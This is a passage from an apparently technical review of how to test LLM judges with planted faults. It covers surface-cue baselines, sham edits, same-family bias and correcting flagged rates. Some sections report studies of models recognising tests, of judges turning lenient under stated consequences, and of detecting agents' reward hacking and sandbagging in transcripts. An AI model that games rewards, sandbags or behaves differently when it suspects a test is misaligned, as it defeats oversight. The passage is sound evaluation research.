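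A simple baseline shows how much a judge could gain from surface features. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors to pick which of two answers a benchmark labels as better, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time. The predictors used features such as length, punctuation and formatting, which leave out most of the meaning.

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Surface-only accuracy |
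|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | How each pair was built | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | How each pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How each pair was built | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| Synthetic set of scientific claims | How each pair was built | 99.6% |

In the last set, the preferred texts all fall within a narrow range of lengths. A judge could agree with almost every label by using length alone, so its agreement doesn't show that it can assess anything else. The MT-Bench result is harder to interpret because people may like longer answers, in which case the labels record their preferences correctly.

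Removing one cue can create another. RewardBench limited the length of the better answer to keep judges from benefiting from a preference for long answers, and as a result the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench came closest to chance, probably because it includes each pair at three levels of style, which makes style a weak clue to the better answer.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the baseline must be given the records in the same form as the judge, singly or in pairs. This is sensible, but their evidence is weaker than it looks because they compare chance-corrected agreement for single answers with plain accuracy for pairs. When both are corrected for chance, the predictor scored 0.30 on single MT-Bench answers and 0.35 on pairs.

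An experimenter can train the same kind of baseline on some of the planted and null records and test it on others, keeping matched records on the same side of the split so that the baseline can't learn from a near-copy. The experimenter should report the baseline's J next to the judge's. In the warehouse, a judge with a J of 0.37 might just be counting route changes, but one with a J of 0.85 must be using something else.

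The baseline finds only the kinds of cue that someone thought to include, but a language model may find others. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026) asks a model whether a row of a table is real or synthetic, along with its confidence and a reason. The experimenter could similarly show a model two logs, ask which one was altered, and check its reasons for cues the baseline missed.

### Sham edits

A sham edit makes the same kind of change to a null record as was made to a planted record, but without adding the pattern. It is similar to sham surgery in some trials, where the control patients get an incision but not the operation.

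In the null shifts of the warehouse, the program can pick 40 windows at random from those without an alarm and raise robot 7's probability of changing route to 0.5 in them. Both kinds of shift then have 920 windows at 0.2 and 40 at 0.5, so the total number of route changes follows the same distribution in both, and the counting rule's J falls to 0. The reference detector's false alarm rate stays at 4.3% because the alarm windows of the null shifts are unchanged.

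The experimenter can then pair each planted shift with a sham shift from the same seed. A judge that responds to the pattern will flag the planted shift but not the sham, while a judge that responds to something the two shifts share, such as a busy morning, will tend to flag both or neither.

Sham edits also make results on text easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues gave edited scientific claims to seven judges, most of them small models. Some edits exaggerated a claim beyond its evidence, for example by changing "some" to "all". The sham edits changed only layout, tone or clause order. On average, the judges changed their verdicts on 31.9% of the exaggerated claims and 5.5% of the sham edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56.1% and 8.3%. The judges therefore responded to meaning, but on average they missed most of the exaggerations. This is partly because the researchers set each judge's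 threshold so that the judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the sham edits, which makes it less sensitive to every kind of edit.

A sham edit can change the meaning by accident. The researchers had also planned to pad sentences with harmless filler, but the generating model added phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim that isn't in the evidence. For 67.4% of the first 46 padded sentences, most human annotators thought the padding had changed the claim. Rewriting the prompt three times didn't help. A program that rejected a fixed list of phrases reduced the share to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed so much about padding that the researchers left it out. Without the human check, a judge that correctly objected to "as is well known" would have been marked wrong.

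### A generator and a judge from the same family

A judge may favour text from a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to 30,000 prompts, and trained small "student" models on each set. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as the judge. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of 50%. The score for a pair of teachers is the mean of this excess across their two students.

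| Pair of teachers and judges | Leakage score, range over four tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% to 37.1% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.1% to 25.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% to 2.3% |

Both pairs with a large effect include Gemini, so the bias may depend on the models involved rather than apply to judges in general. All three models date from 2024, and the judges chose the better of two answers rather than looking for a planted fault.

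Newer evidence on a different task shows little favouritism. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), six models read transcripts of real use from all six and judged whether each came from an evaluation. The average score was 0.498 when the judge and the generator came from the same family and 0.521 when they didn't. The generator's identity mattered more, accounting for 11.25% of the variation in scores, and all the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. A judge can therefore react to a generator's style even when the two models are unrelated.

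Evaluators can test whether relatedness between generator and judge affects the results by planting the same faults with generators from two model families and giving both sets to judges from both. Suppose judge A catches 90% of the faults written by its own family and 75% of those written by family B. If judge B shows the reverse, relatedness is a likely cause. If judge B also catches 90% and 75%, family B's faults are harder to find, or broken, as DeepSeek's were in Ballı's test. Chen and colleagues took a simpler precaution and used three separate families, one to write the edits, one to check them and one to judge them.

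A program like the warehouse simulation avoids this problem because it doesn't belong to a model family. But if a model wrote the program's rules, they might still contain patterns that other models in the same family as that model would predict.

### Patterns that a trivial rule can find

Researchers who detect anomalies in measurements over time found this problem before LLM judges existed. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020), Wu and Keogh claimed that most examples in popular benchmarks had at least one of four flaws, and that much of the field's apparent progress might be an illusion. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) describes data sets in which the anomalies come at the end of each sequence, so a detector can improve its score by guessing that the last part is anomalous.

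Some of this has since improved. *PaAno* (2026) uses a newer benchmark with corrected labels and drops point adjustment, a scoring convention that counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags a single moment in it.

Injected faults in online services can also be too easy. Fang and colleagues wrote a deliberately crude program, SimpleRCA, to find which service caused a failure. It raises an alert when a measurement exceeds its usual range, when responses become several times slower, or when a log contains many words such as "ERROR". It then names the service with the most alerts as the cause. The table shows how often its first guess was right on some of the data sets they tried.

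| Data set | Published method | SimpleRCA |
|---|---|---|
| RE3-SS | 0% (BARO) | 83% |
| RE2-TT | 67% (BARO) | 80% |
| Nezha-TT | 87% (Nezha) | 93% |
| Nezha-OB | 93% (Nezha) | 91% |
| Eadro-TT | 99% (Eadro) | 81% |

The first row exaggerates the difference between BARO and SimpleRCA. BARO never ranked the right service first on RE3-SS, but it ranked it in the top three 83% of the time, compared with 90% for SimpleRCA. Still, counting alerts works well on most of these data sets because the faulty service usually shows the strongest symptoms. On the researchers' own harder benchmark, where faults spread through more services and traffic keeps changing, eleven published methods were right only 21% of the time on average, and the best reached 37%.

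A trivial rule's performance therefore sets a lower limit for a useful judge, and the reference detector's sets an upper one. If a word search finds 95% of the planted faults without false alarms, a judge that also finds 95% has shown only that it can match a word search. To show that a judge can do more, the experimenter has to weaken the pattern or add distractors until the trivial rule fails but the reference detector still succeeds. Easy patterns remain useful for exposing failures, because a judge should catch faults that even a trivial rule can find.

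### Judges that recognise a test

Models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. For *EvalDetectBench*, twelve models classified transcripts from a collection of 413 evaluations and 333 cases of real use. Their AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of this performance may reflect the mix of transcripts, because agents' coding and tool use made up 24% of the evaluations and 44% of the real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat the figures as an upper limit on how well a model would recognise tests unprompted.

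*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of six models. In all six, the classifier could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

A judge's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the judge's verdicts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. Both studies looked at models that were being tested themselves, not at judges reading records of others' behaviour.

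In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judge models label the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, sometimes adding a sentence to the prompt about what the scores would mean for the model that wrote the responses. DeepSeek-R1-32B normally flagged 33.1% of a group of subtly harmful responses, but only 23.3% when the prompt said that high scores would lead to the judged model's release to millions of users. A keyword search of DeepSeek's 4,560 pieces of reasoning found no mention of these consequences, so someone reading the reasoning would probably not have noticed the effect.

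The judges were more lenient or unchanged in 58 of the 72 comparisons. The researchers report that this is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but they counted ties as leniency and treated comparisons that reuse the same responses as independent. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 with some randomness in its output, which may account for part of its 9.8-point drop. The added sentence was about consequences rather than testing, so the experiment shows that words outside the record can shift a verdict, but not that a judge's suspicion that it is being tested does.

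The safest precaution is to use exactly the same prompt in the test as in real use, without words like "synthetic" or "calibration". It also helps to include null records from the same simulator. If they look as artificial as the planted ones, the judge can't identify which shifts contain the pattern just by recognising the simulator. Recognising it could still lower the judge's threshold, so that it flags more shifts of both kinds. To check for this, the experimenter can have a separate copy of the model rate how artificial each record seems, then compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the most and least artificial records at the same pattern strength.

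### Prompts tuned on one generator

A prompt, like a trained model, can fit the quirks of one generator. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues looked for the best questions to ask each judge about its transcripts. Using a fifth of the transcripts, they tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions from a list of 20. The best of so many combinations will score well partly by luck, so they also checked it on transcripts they hadn't used to choose it. A fixed set of questions that earlier researchers had chosen using GPT-4.1 lowered AUROC by up to 0.08 for some of the other judges. An experimenter who changes the judge should therefore tune the prompt again.

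Cues that work on one set of records may also fail on another. Chen and colleagues trained their surface-only predictor on one benchmark and tested it on a different one. Only two combinations had comparable labels, and the predictor's chance-corrected agreement on them was 0.16 and 0.11. The researchers describe these results as far below those within a single benchmark. Most of what the predictor had learned applied only to the benchmark it was trained on. Someone who rewrites a prompt after reading the judge's mistakes on one generator's records can unknowingly pick up the same sort of cue.

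Suppose the warehouse experimenter notices that the judge misses route changes, and adds an instruction to count those that occur in the 30 seconds after each alarm. The results below are invented.

| Test records | J before tuning | J after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Same simulator, same reaction, new seeds | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Same simulator, robot 7 slows down instead | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| A second simulator, same reaction | 0.60 | 0.66 |

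Testing on new seeds alone would suggest a large improvement. New seeds protect against a prompt that fits the chance events of particular shifts, but every shift from the simulator has the same event codes, traffic and kind of reaction. The second row shows that the new instruction draws the judge's attention away from speeds. The third row suggests that much of the gain depended on details of the first simulator, such as a log that records every route change on its own line.

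The final test should therefore include at least one pattern family and one generator that were not used in tuning. With four pattern families and three generators, for example, the experimenter could tune on three families from two generators, then test on the fourth family from the third generator. Testing the new family and the new generator separately as well shows which of them causes a drop in performance. The held-out generator should preferably be written by someone who hasn't seen the code for the others, since programs by the same person are likely to share assumptions.

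## Whether results on synthetic data predict results on real data

A planted test can support two claims about real records. The weaker claim, ranking transfer, is that the judge that does best on synthetic records will also do best on real ones. This is enough to choose between two judges or two prompts. The stronger claim, error-rate invariance, is that a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on synthetic and real records. The warehouse owner could correct her judge's 11.3% to about 2% only if this claim held.

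Both claims depend on the mix of faults. Suppose robot 7 reacts to an alarm by either changing route or slowing down. In the simulator, 90% of the planted reactions are changes of route, but in the real warehouse only half are. The invented figures below show the share of reactions that each of three judges catches.

| | Changes of route | Slowdowns | Simulator (90% changes of route) | Real warehouse (50%) |
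|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| Judge B | 80% | 70% | 79% | 75% |
| Judge C | 75% | 35% | 71% | 55% |

All three judges have a lower sensitivity in the real warehouse, although how well each one detects each kind of reaction has not changed. Judge A stays ahead of judge C because it is better at both kinds, but judge B overtakes judge A because it is much better at slowdowns, which were rare in the simulator. A ranking is safest when one judge is better at every kind, and an experimenter can check this by reporting sensitivity separately for each. The example assumes that real slowdowns are as easy to find as simulated ones, which may not be true.

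### Rankings of text metrics

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) tested ranking transfer for text metrics, which are programs that score a text by comparing it with a reference answer. BLEU, for example, counts the words and phrases that the two texts share, while COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. Researchers normally check a metric by correlating its scores with people's ratings. Eigler and colleagues instead correlated the scores with how much a language model had damaged the reference answers.

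The model received an answer and a damage level from 0 to 5. The definitions below are for question answering. The example sentences are invented, starting from "The museum in Brno opened in 1961."

| Level | Instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Paraphrase | Brno's museum opened in 1961. |
| 1 | Simplify, but keep the meaning true | The museum in Brno opened in the early 1960s. |
| 2 | Leave out a detail | The museum opened in 1961. |
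| 3 | Get one detail slightly wrong | The museum in Brno opened in 1964. |
| 4 | Replace the main subject or object | The theatre in Brno opened in 1961. |
| 5 | Give a fluent answer that is completely wrong | The museum is in Lisbon and opened in 1890. |

A good metric should give lower scores as the damage level rises. For each metric *i*, the researchers calculated two Spearman rank correlations, one on real outputs with human ratings and one on the damaged texts:

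r_hum(i) = ρ(scores of metric i, human ratings)

r_syn(i) = ρ(scores of metric i, −damage level)

The minus sign is there because a high damage level means a bad text. The meta-correlation then compares the two lists across all the metrics:

MC = ρ(r_hum, r_syn)

The agreement score is 1 if the synthetic data ranks the metrics in the same order as the human ratings do. The researchers compared 28 versions of seven metrics. Three open models degraded the data, each with and without worked examples in the prompt, which gave six synthetic versions of every dataset.

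| Task | Lowest meta-correlation | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in Czech | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Questions in Slovak | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Questions in Ukrainian | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Reading comprehension in English | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| News summaries | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Translation, English to Czech | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Translation, English to Icelandic | 0.27 | 0.51 |

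The synthetic data ranked the metrics well for questions in Czech and Slovak. It did much worse on most of the translation tasks. With only 28 versions, a correlation below about 0.37 could easily be due to chance. Eigler and colleagues suggest that English-to-Czech systems are all so good that there is little difference between them to rank. By the same reasoning, metrics should be easier to rank for languages that translation systems handle less well, but the synthetic data did no better on Icelandic than on Czech.

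The high figures for Czech to Ukrainian are partly an artefact. The standard version of ROUGE, another metric that counts shared words, discards Cyrillic letters before comparing texts. All four versions of ROUGE therefore come last on Ukrainian, whether metrics are ranked against human labels or damage levels. This alone would produce a meta-correlation of about 0.37, even if the two rankings of the other 24 metrics were unrelated. To reach 0.79 to 0.95 overall, the rankings of those 24 must still correlate at roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

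The meta-correlation depended heavily on which model did the damage. On news summaries, it was 0.04 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.83 with Qwen 3 30B, both given worked examples. Rewording the prompt had much less effect, at least for questions in Czech. Without human ratings, a user can't tell which of the two models to trust, and the researchers accept that a new task may need a small pilot set of human ratings.

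Even where synthetic data gives the same ranking as real data, the correlations differ. The table shows four metrics on synthetic data that Llama 4 Scout made by degrading text after seeing worked examples.

| Metric | Czech questions, human ratings | Czech questions, damage levels | Czech to Ukrainian, human ratings | Czech to Ukrainian, damage levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (single words) | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
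| chrF | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| COMET (2022) | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The meta-correlation is about 0.90 for the Czech questions and 0.95 for the translations. Yet the synthetic data understates every metric's performance on the questions and overstates it on the translations, so a correction worked out on one task could not be used for the other.

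All of this evidence concerns metrics rather than LLM judges. A judge can be misled by things that don't affect a word count, such as a confident tone, so the ranking of several judges could change between synthetic and real data. Many of the 28 metric versions are also closely related, such as BLEU with phrases of one to four words, which makes their ranking easier to recover than a ranking of 28 unrelated methods.

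### Error rates on students' answers

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges on real and synthetic answers in *RealMath-Eval*. They collected 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 maths problems, and turned them into typed English text. They then had seven models, most of them small, write another 224 answers to the same problems while imitating a student. Human experts graded both sets in the same way, and the two sets have a similar spread of marks.

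Four judges marked each answer using the problem, a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table shows the mean squared error (the average squared difference from the experts' mark) and the share of answers where the judge was off by at least two points. The worked examples in the paper are marked out of 14.

| Judge | Squared error, synthetic | Squared error, students | Off by 2 or more, synthetic | Off by 2 or more, students |
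|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.24 | 2.96 | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1.42 | 2.67 | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 5.28 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.12 | 7.57 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

The judges rank almost the same on real data as on synthetic data. Gemini and Qwen swap places at the top, where the gap is small, and the other two keep their places. The rank correlation is 0.8, but a random ordering of four judges would score at least that high one time in six, so this is weak evidence that rankings on synthetic data predict rankings on real data.

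The error rates clearly don't carry over from synthetic answers to real ones. Based on its error rate on the synthetic answers, Gemini should have misjudged about 29 of the 224 students by two points or more, but it misjudged about 64. Qwen and GPT-5.2 also did noticeably worse on the students' answers. DeepSeek's gap of five percentage points could be chance, and its error rate on the synthetic answers was already so high that it had less room to rise.

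Inconsistent human marking can't explain much of this. A second person re-marked 50 of the student answers, gave the same mark on 82% of them, and never differed by two points or more. Bias towards related models doesn't fit the results either. Several generators came from the Qwen and DeepSeek families and none from Google or OpenAI, but the error grew most for Gemini and GPT-5.2.

### Why students were harder to mark

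Mao and colleagues think that the synthetic mistakes are less varied and more predictable than real ones. To measure variety, they used a model to embed the passages that had lost marks, which places passages with similar meanings close together. The average distance from a mistake to its nearest neighbours was 0.114 for the synthetic answers and 0.176 for the students' answers. To measure predictability, they recorded how much probability a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave to the words that came next as it read each faulty passage step by step. The average was 0.33 for synthetic mistakes and 0.11 for students' mistakes.

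The difference in variety depends partly on which models wrote the answers. Removing the Qwen generators raised the distance between synthetic mistakes from 65% to 85% of the distance between students' mistakes. The researchers also sampled most generators two or three times per problem, some with almost no randomness, which can produce near-copies of the same mistake that lie close together. A set written by more models might be much closer to the students' in variety.

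The predictability measure also tends to give long steps higher scores than short ones, because it takes the highest probability that the model gives to any word in the next step. A more standard measure showed a difference in the same direction, so the two sets probably do differ in predictability. It is a reasonable guess that this difference is linked to the difference in the judges' errors, but the evidence would be more convincing if it showed that the judges made larger errors on the less predictable answers within the student set.

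Part of the problem is how the judges gave partial credit. One student made an algebra mistake at the start of a question, and the experts gave 2 marks out of 14. Gemini pointed out the mistake in its explanation but gave 11 marks, because the later steps followed correctly from the wrong formula. In another case, it gave full marks to an answer that skipped required steps, reasoning that the student must have done them. A judge that only had to say whether the answer contained a mistake might have done better on the first answer. The gap in marks therefore may not equal the gap in sensitivity for a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts.

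Changing the prompt didn't help. The researchers asked Gemini for an extra verification step, combined several verdicts, and showed it two marked answers to the same problem, but it never matched the experts on more than 40% of the students' answers. They also rewrote 72 badly judged answers in a tidier format, and the judge's scores for 64 of them were still off by at least two points. Because they had picked those 72 for being misjudged, the judge would probably have scored a few more accurately on a second reading even without the rewriting.

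The study's results may not fully apply to tests that use planted mistakes. Models made the mistakes in its synthetic answers while imitating students, and deliberately planted mistakes could be easier or harder to find. The study also covers only one school subject, and its real records came from people. Real AI agent logs come from a model, so the difference between real and synthetic data may be smaller there.

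### Mistakes that look real one at a time

Imitating individual mistakes more closely may not solve the problem. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write programs with the kind of logical error a beginner would make. They compared these programs with 74,080 distinct faulty programs that university students had submitted for the same 37 exercises.

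The comparison turns each program into a tree that represents its structure and counts the edits needed to change one tree into another. The average distance between a model's own programs measures how varied its mistakes are, and the average distance from each program to the nearest student program measures how realistic they are. When Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly criticised and revised its programs, they were on average 16.4 edits from the nearest student program, among the closest matches in the study. But revision seems to have narrowed the range of mistakes, since the average distance between the model's own programs was 46.9, compared with 63.3 when it wrote them in one go.

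The researchers then showed 401 programs, about half of them by students, to two experts who didn't know the source. The researchers concluded that the synthetic errors were "functionally indistinguishable" from real ones. The synthetic programs all came from the set-up with Claude Sonnet 4 and revision, so the result is little evidence about the other models. Only one expert rated each program, so there is also little evidence about how far two experts would agree.

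Even perfect realism of this kind wouldn't guarantee the right error rates. A hundred copies of one common student mistake would be very close to real programs and would fool any expert who saw them one at a time, but they would measure only a judge's sensitivity to that mistake. The three warehouse judges at the start of this section have the same problem, because each simulated reaction could be realistic while the mix is wrong. Keramati and colleagues also found that exercises with more student attempts led to more varied but less student-like errors. Synthetic data may therefore be least realistic on the tasks where people struggle most.

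### A case where synthetic and natural scores were close

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers tested 13 models that answer questions using documents from a company's search system. When two of the documents contradict each other, a good answer should point this out. The researchers found only 27 such conflicts in the company's logs, so they had a language model write contradictory passages for another 282 cases.

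| Average over the models | Natural conflicts | Synthetic conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer points out the conflict | 36.0% | 32.2% |
| Answer follows every instruction | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Share of instructions followed | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| Share of claims that the documents support | 82.7% | 68.4% |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. Miao and colleagues treat the first two as the core measures and conclude that their synthetic conflicts are as difficult as natural ones.

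A difference that isn't significant may only mean that the sample is too small, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test. In this test, two averages count as equivalent if the 95% interval for their difference lies entirely inside a fixed margin, here 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The rate on synthetic conflicts was 32%, so a true rate on natural ones anywhere from 12% to 52% would be within the margin. For answers that follow every instruction, even a natural rate of zero would be within it. The 14-point fall in the share of supported claims is also inside the margin.

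Such a margin is very wide for a judge. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity were each 0.2 lower on real logs, its J would fall from 0.65 to 0.25.

The small number of natural conflicts, 27, is a bigger problem than the margin. If a single model noticed 10 of them, the 95% interval for its detection rate would be 22% to 56%. Averaging over 13 models doesn't remove this uncertainty, because all of them were tested on the same 27 conflicts, and a different 27 might have been easier or harder for every model. The data are compatible with synthetic conflicts being about as hard to notice as natural ones, and also with a difference large enough to invalidate a correction based on synthetic conflicts.

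The study tested models that write answers, and an LLM judge decided whether each answer mentioned the conflict. But noticing that two documents disagree is similar to what a judge does when it compares a log with a rule. A contradiction between two passages may also be easier to imitate than a student's reasoning, because it requires changing only one fact.

### Natural and prompted behaviour in agents' logs

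The closest thing to a comparison for agents' logs comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. Its MALT dataset contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Some show reward hacking, where the agent gets a good score by ignoring the task's rules. Others show sandbagging, where the agent deliberately does worse than it could. METR gave the transcripts to several LLM judges, which scored each one from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question. GPT-5 was the best judge overall.

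| | Reward hacking | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Where the examples came from | 103 runs where the agent did it unprompted | Mostly 1,505 runs where METR had told the agent to do it |
| AUROC of the best judge | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Caught, with 5% false alarms | 87% | 78% |
| J at that threshold | 0.82 | 0.73 |

On these figures, natural behaviour was easier to detect than prompted behaviour, the opposite of the result for the students' answers. But the two columns differ in both the behaviour and its origin, so we can't tell which caused the gap. METR found that hiding the agent's written reasoning from the judge made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking, though few of the reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning. This suggests that the behaviour itself explains at least some of the gap.

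Filling in the missing comparisons would be difficult. Reward hacking occurs naturally, but METR tried to prompt agents to do it and reports that this didn't work very well. Researchers can plant sandbagging, but when METR searched for natural examples, it found only mild ones, such as agents that gave up early, possibly for innocent reasons.

The natural examples may also be unusually easy to detect. METR found them by looking for suspicious scores, searching for keywords and using a model to pick out transcripts, so the set leaves out behaviour that all three methods would miss. METR noticed that its judges had missed a few obvious cases of reward hacking that turned up in other ways. The 87% sensitivity therefore applies to the cases people found, and sensitivity across all real cases could be lower.

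Agents prompted to misbehave often mentioned the instruction, which would have given the answer away, so METR had a model remove those remarks. It ran every transcript with visible reasoning through the same step, including the natural and harmless ones, as with a sham edit. METR still warns that the prompted behaviour is often obvious and that the results may overestimate how well a judge would do in practice. It considers strong results on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

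### Judges on agents' own mistakes

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, tested judges on 148 logs of agents fixing software bugs or searching the web for answers to questions. People had marked the agents' mistakes in these logs, and the judge had to locate each mistake and choose its category from a detailed list. The best judge, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and category right for 18.3% of the mistakes in the search logs and 5.0% in the software logs.

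These scores are much lower than those on the planted tests. In the test by Dev and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o caught 14 of 16 planted violations. But that task has little in common with TRAIL. The judges in that test gave one verdict on a whole transcript, and guessing would have been right half the time. A log in TRAIL contains 5.7 mistakes on average, and the judge gets credit only for a mistake that it both locates and classifies. Gemini found the right location for 54.6% of the mistakes in the search logs, so much of the low score comes from also requiring the right category.

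The logs are also long. The software logs average about 617,000 tokens, and the longest logs exceed most of the judges' context limits. Three of the eight judges couldn't read the software logs. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer, so a test with faults planted in short transcripts would have overestimated these judges' accuracy even if the faults had been perfectly realistic.

Only four of TRAIL's 148 logs are free of mistakes, which is too few to measure how often a judge raises a false alarm on a clean log. Some of the mistakes are also not entirely natural. For the software tasks, Deshpande and colleagues gave the agent extra restrictions, such as limits on the length of its output, partly to make it go wrong more often. The restrictions didn't dictate which mistakes the agent made, so the mistakes are more realistic than scripted ones, but their frequency is a poor guide to how often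 agents go wrong in ordinary use.

A fair comparison would plant faults in logs that match those with natural faults in length and come from the same agents, then score the judge on both kinds of fault by the same rules. Deshpande and colleagues propose altering existing logs to get more examples of rare but serious failures. If common mistakes were planted this way too, the difference between the judge's two scores would show how much planted faults overstate or understate its sensitivity on that kind of log.

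## Correcting rates on real data with error rates from planted data

Suppose the owner of the invented warehouse runs the judge on 2,000 of her own logs, and it flags 210 of them, or 10.5%. She wants to know how many of the 2,000 shifts really contain a reaction, and how likely any one flag is to be correct. In the planted test, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If error-rate invariance holds, she can use these figures to calculate both.

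### How many flags are right

When a pattern is rare, most flags can be false alarms, as in the earlier example with a base rate of 2%. The table shows what this judge would do with 10,000 logs at three base rates.

| Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Half of the shifts in the planted test contained a reaction, so about 95% of the flags there were correct. That share could be much lower in an owner's own logs if reactions are rarer there, even if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity. If only 1% of shifts contained a reaction, the specificity would have to be above 0.99 for half of the flags to be correct.

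### From the flagged share to the true rate

Call the base rate θ, the sensitivity q1, the specificity q0 and the share of records that the judge flags p. Flags come from records with the pattern, which the judge flags at the rate q1, and from records without it, which the judge flags at the rate 1 − q0:

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Collecting the terms with θ gives

p = θ(q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0)

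and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The corrected rate is the flagged share minus the false alarm rate, all divided by Youden's J. For the warehouse, this gives (0.105 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.065, or 6.5%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges, and show that the uncorrected share is too high when the base rate is below (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1) and too low when it is above. For the warehouse judge, that threshold is 0.05/0.15, or 33%, so the uncorrected share is too high for any pattern present in less than a third of the shifts.

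### How precise the corrected rate is

The corrected rate is uncertain because the real logs, the null records used to measure specificity, and the planted records used to measure sensitivity are all limited in number. Lee and colleagues compute a confidence interval by adding up these three sources of uncertainty and dividing the result by J, so a poor judge gives a wide interval. They also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each measured error rate, which keeps the interval from being too narrow when the samples are small.

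In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and flags 30% of a practically unlimited number of records. They report that about 200 calibration items bring the interval's width below 0.1. This case is favourable because the flagged share equals the false alarm rate, so the corrected rate is 0 and the half of the interval below 0 doesn't count. Even so, their formula seems to give a width of about 0.13 when half of the 200 items have the pattern. If the judge flagged 50% of the records instead, the same 200 items would give a width of 0.21, and a width of 0.1 would take roughly 900 items.

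For the warehouse, with 200 planted and 200 null shifts, the 95% interval runs from 2.1% to 9.8%. About four fifths of the variance comes from the null shifts, because nearly all real shifts contain no reaction and a small error in the specificity applies to all of them. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of calibration items between the two kinds, which suggests about six null shifts for every planted one here. (Minimising the variance directly gives about ten, because their rule uses the flagged share in place of the true rate.)

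With 5,000 simulated null shifts, the interval shrinks to between 4.8% and 8.3%.

### Corrected rates below zero

Calibration items are much scarcer when people have to label them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often four language models recommend films, toys or businesses that aren't in a given catalogue. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each title with eight similar entries from the catalogue and decided which, if any, was the same item. Ravikumar labelled 201 titles by hand to measure the judge's errors.

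On the toy catalogue, the models' rates ranged from 49% to 61% before the correction and from 44% to 65% after it. On the film catalogue, the correction pushed three of the four rates below zero. Ravikumar explains that only 3 of the labelled film titles were missing from the catalogue, too few to measure how well the judge recognises such titles. Ravikumar keeps the uncorrected rates as the main result.

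The published figures suggest a more specific cause. The judge's only mistake on the 43 labelled films was apparently to reject one of the 40 that were in the catalogue, which gives a false alarm rate of 2.5%. The uncorrected rates for the four models were 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%, so subtracting 2.5 points makes exactly three of them negative. Ravikumar had also sampled titles according to an earlier verdict on whether they were in the catalogue. This probably over-represented rejected titles, which would have inflated the measured false alarm rate.

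A negative corrected rate shows that the measured false alarm rate is too high for these records, because the judge flagged fewer of them than that rate predicts. The calibration sample may have produced too high a rate by chance, or the judge may behave differently on these records. A corrected rate between 0 and 1 may be just as wrong, with no visible sign of the error.

### One flagged share, three true rates

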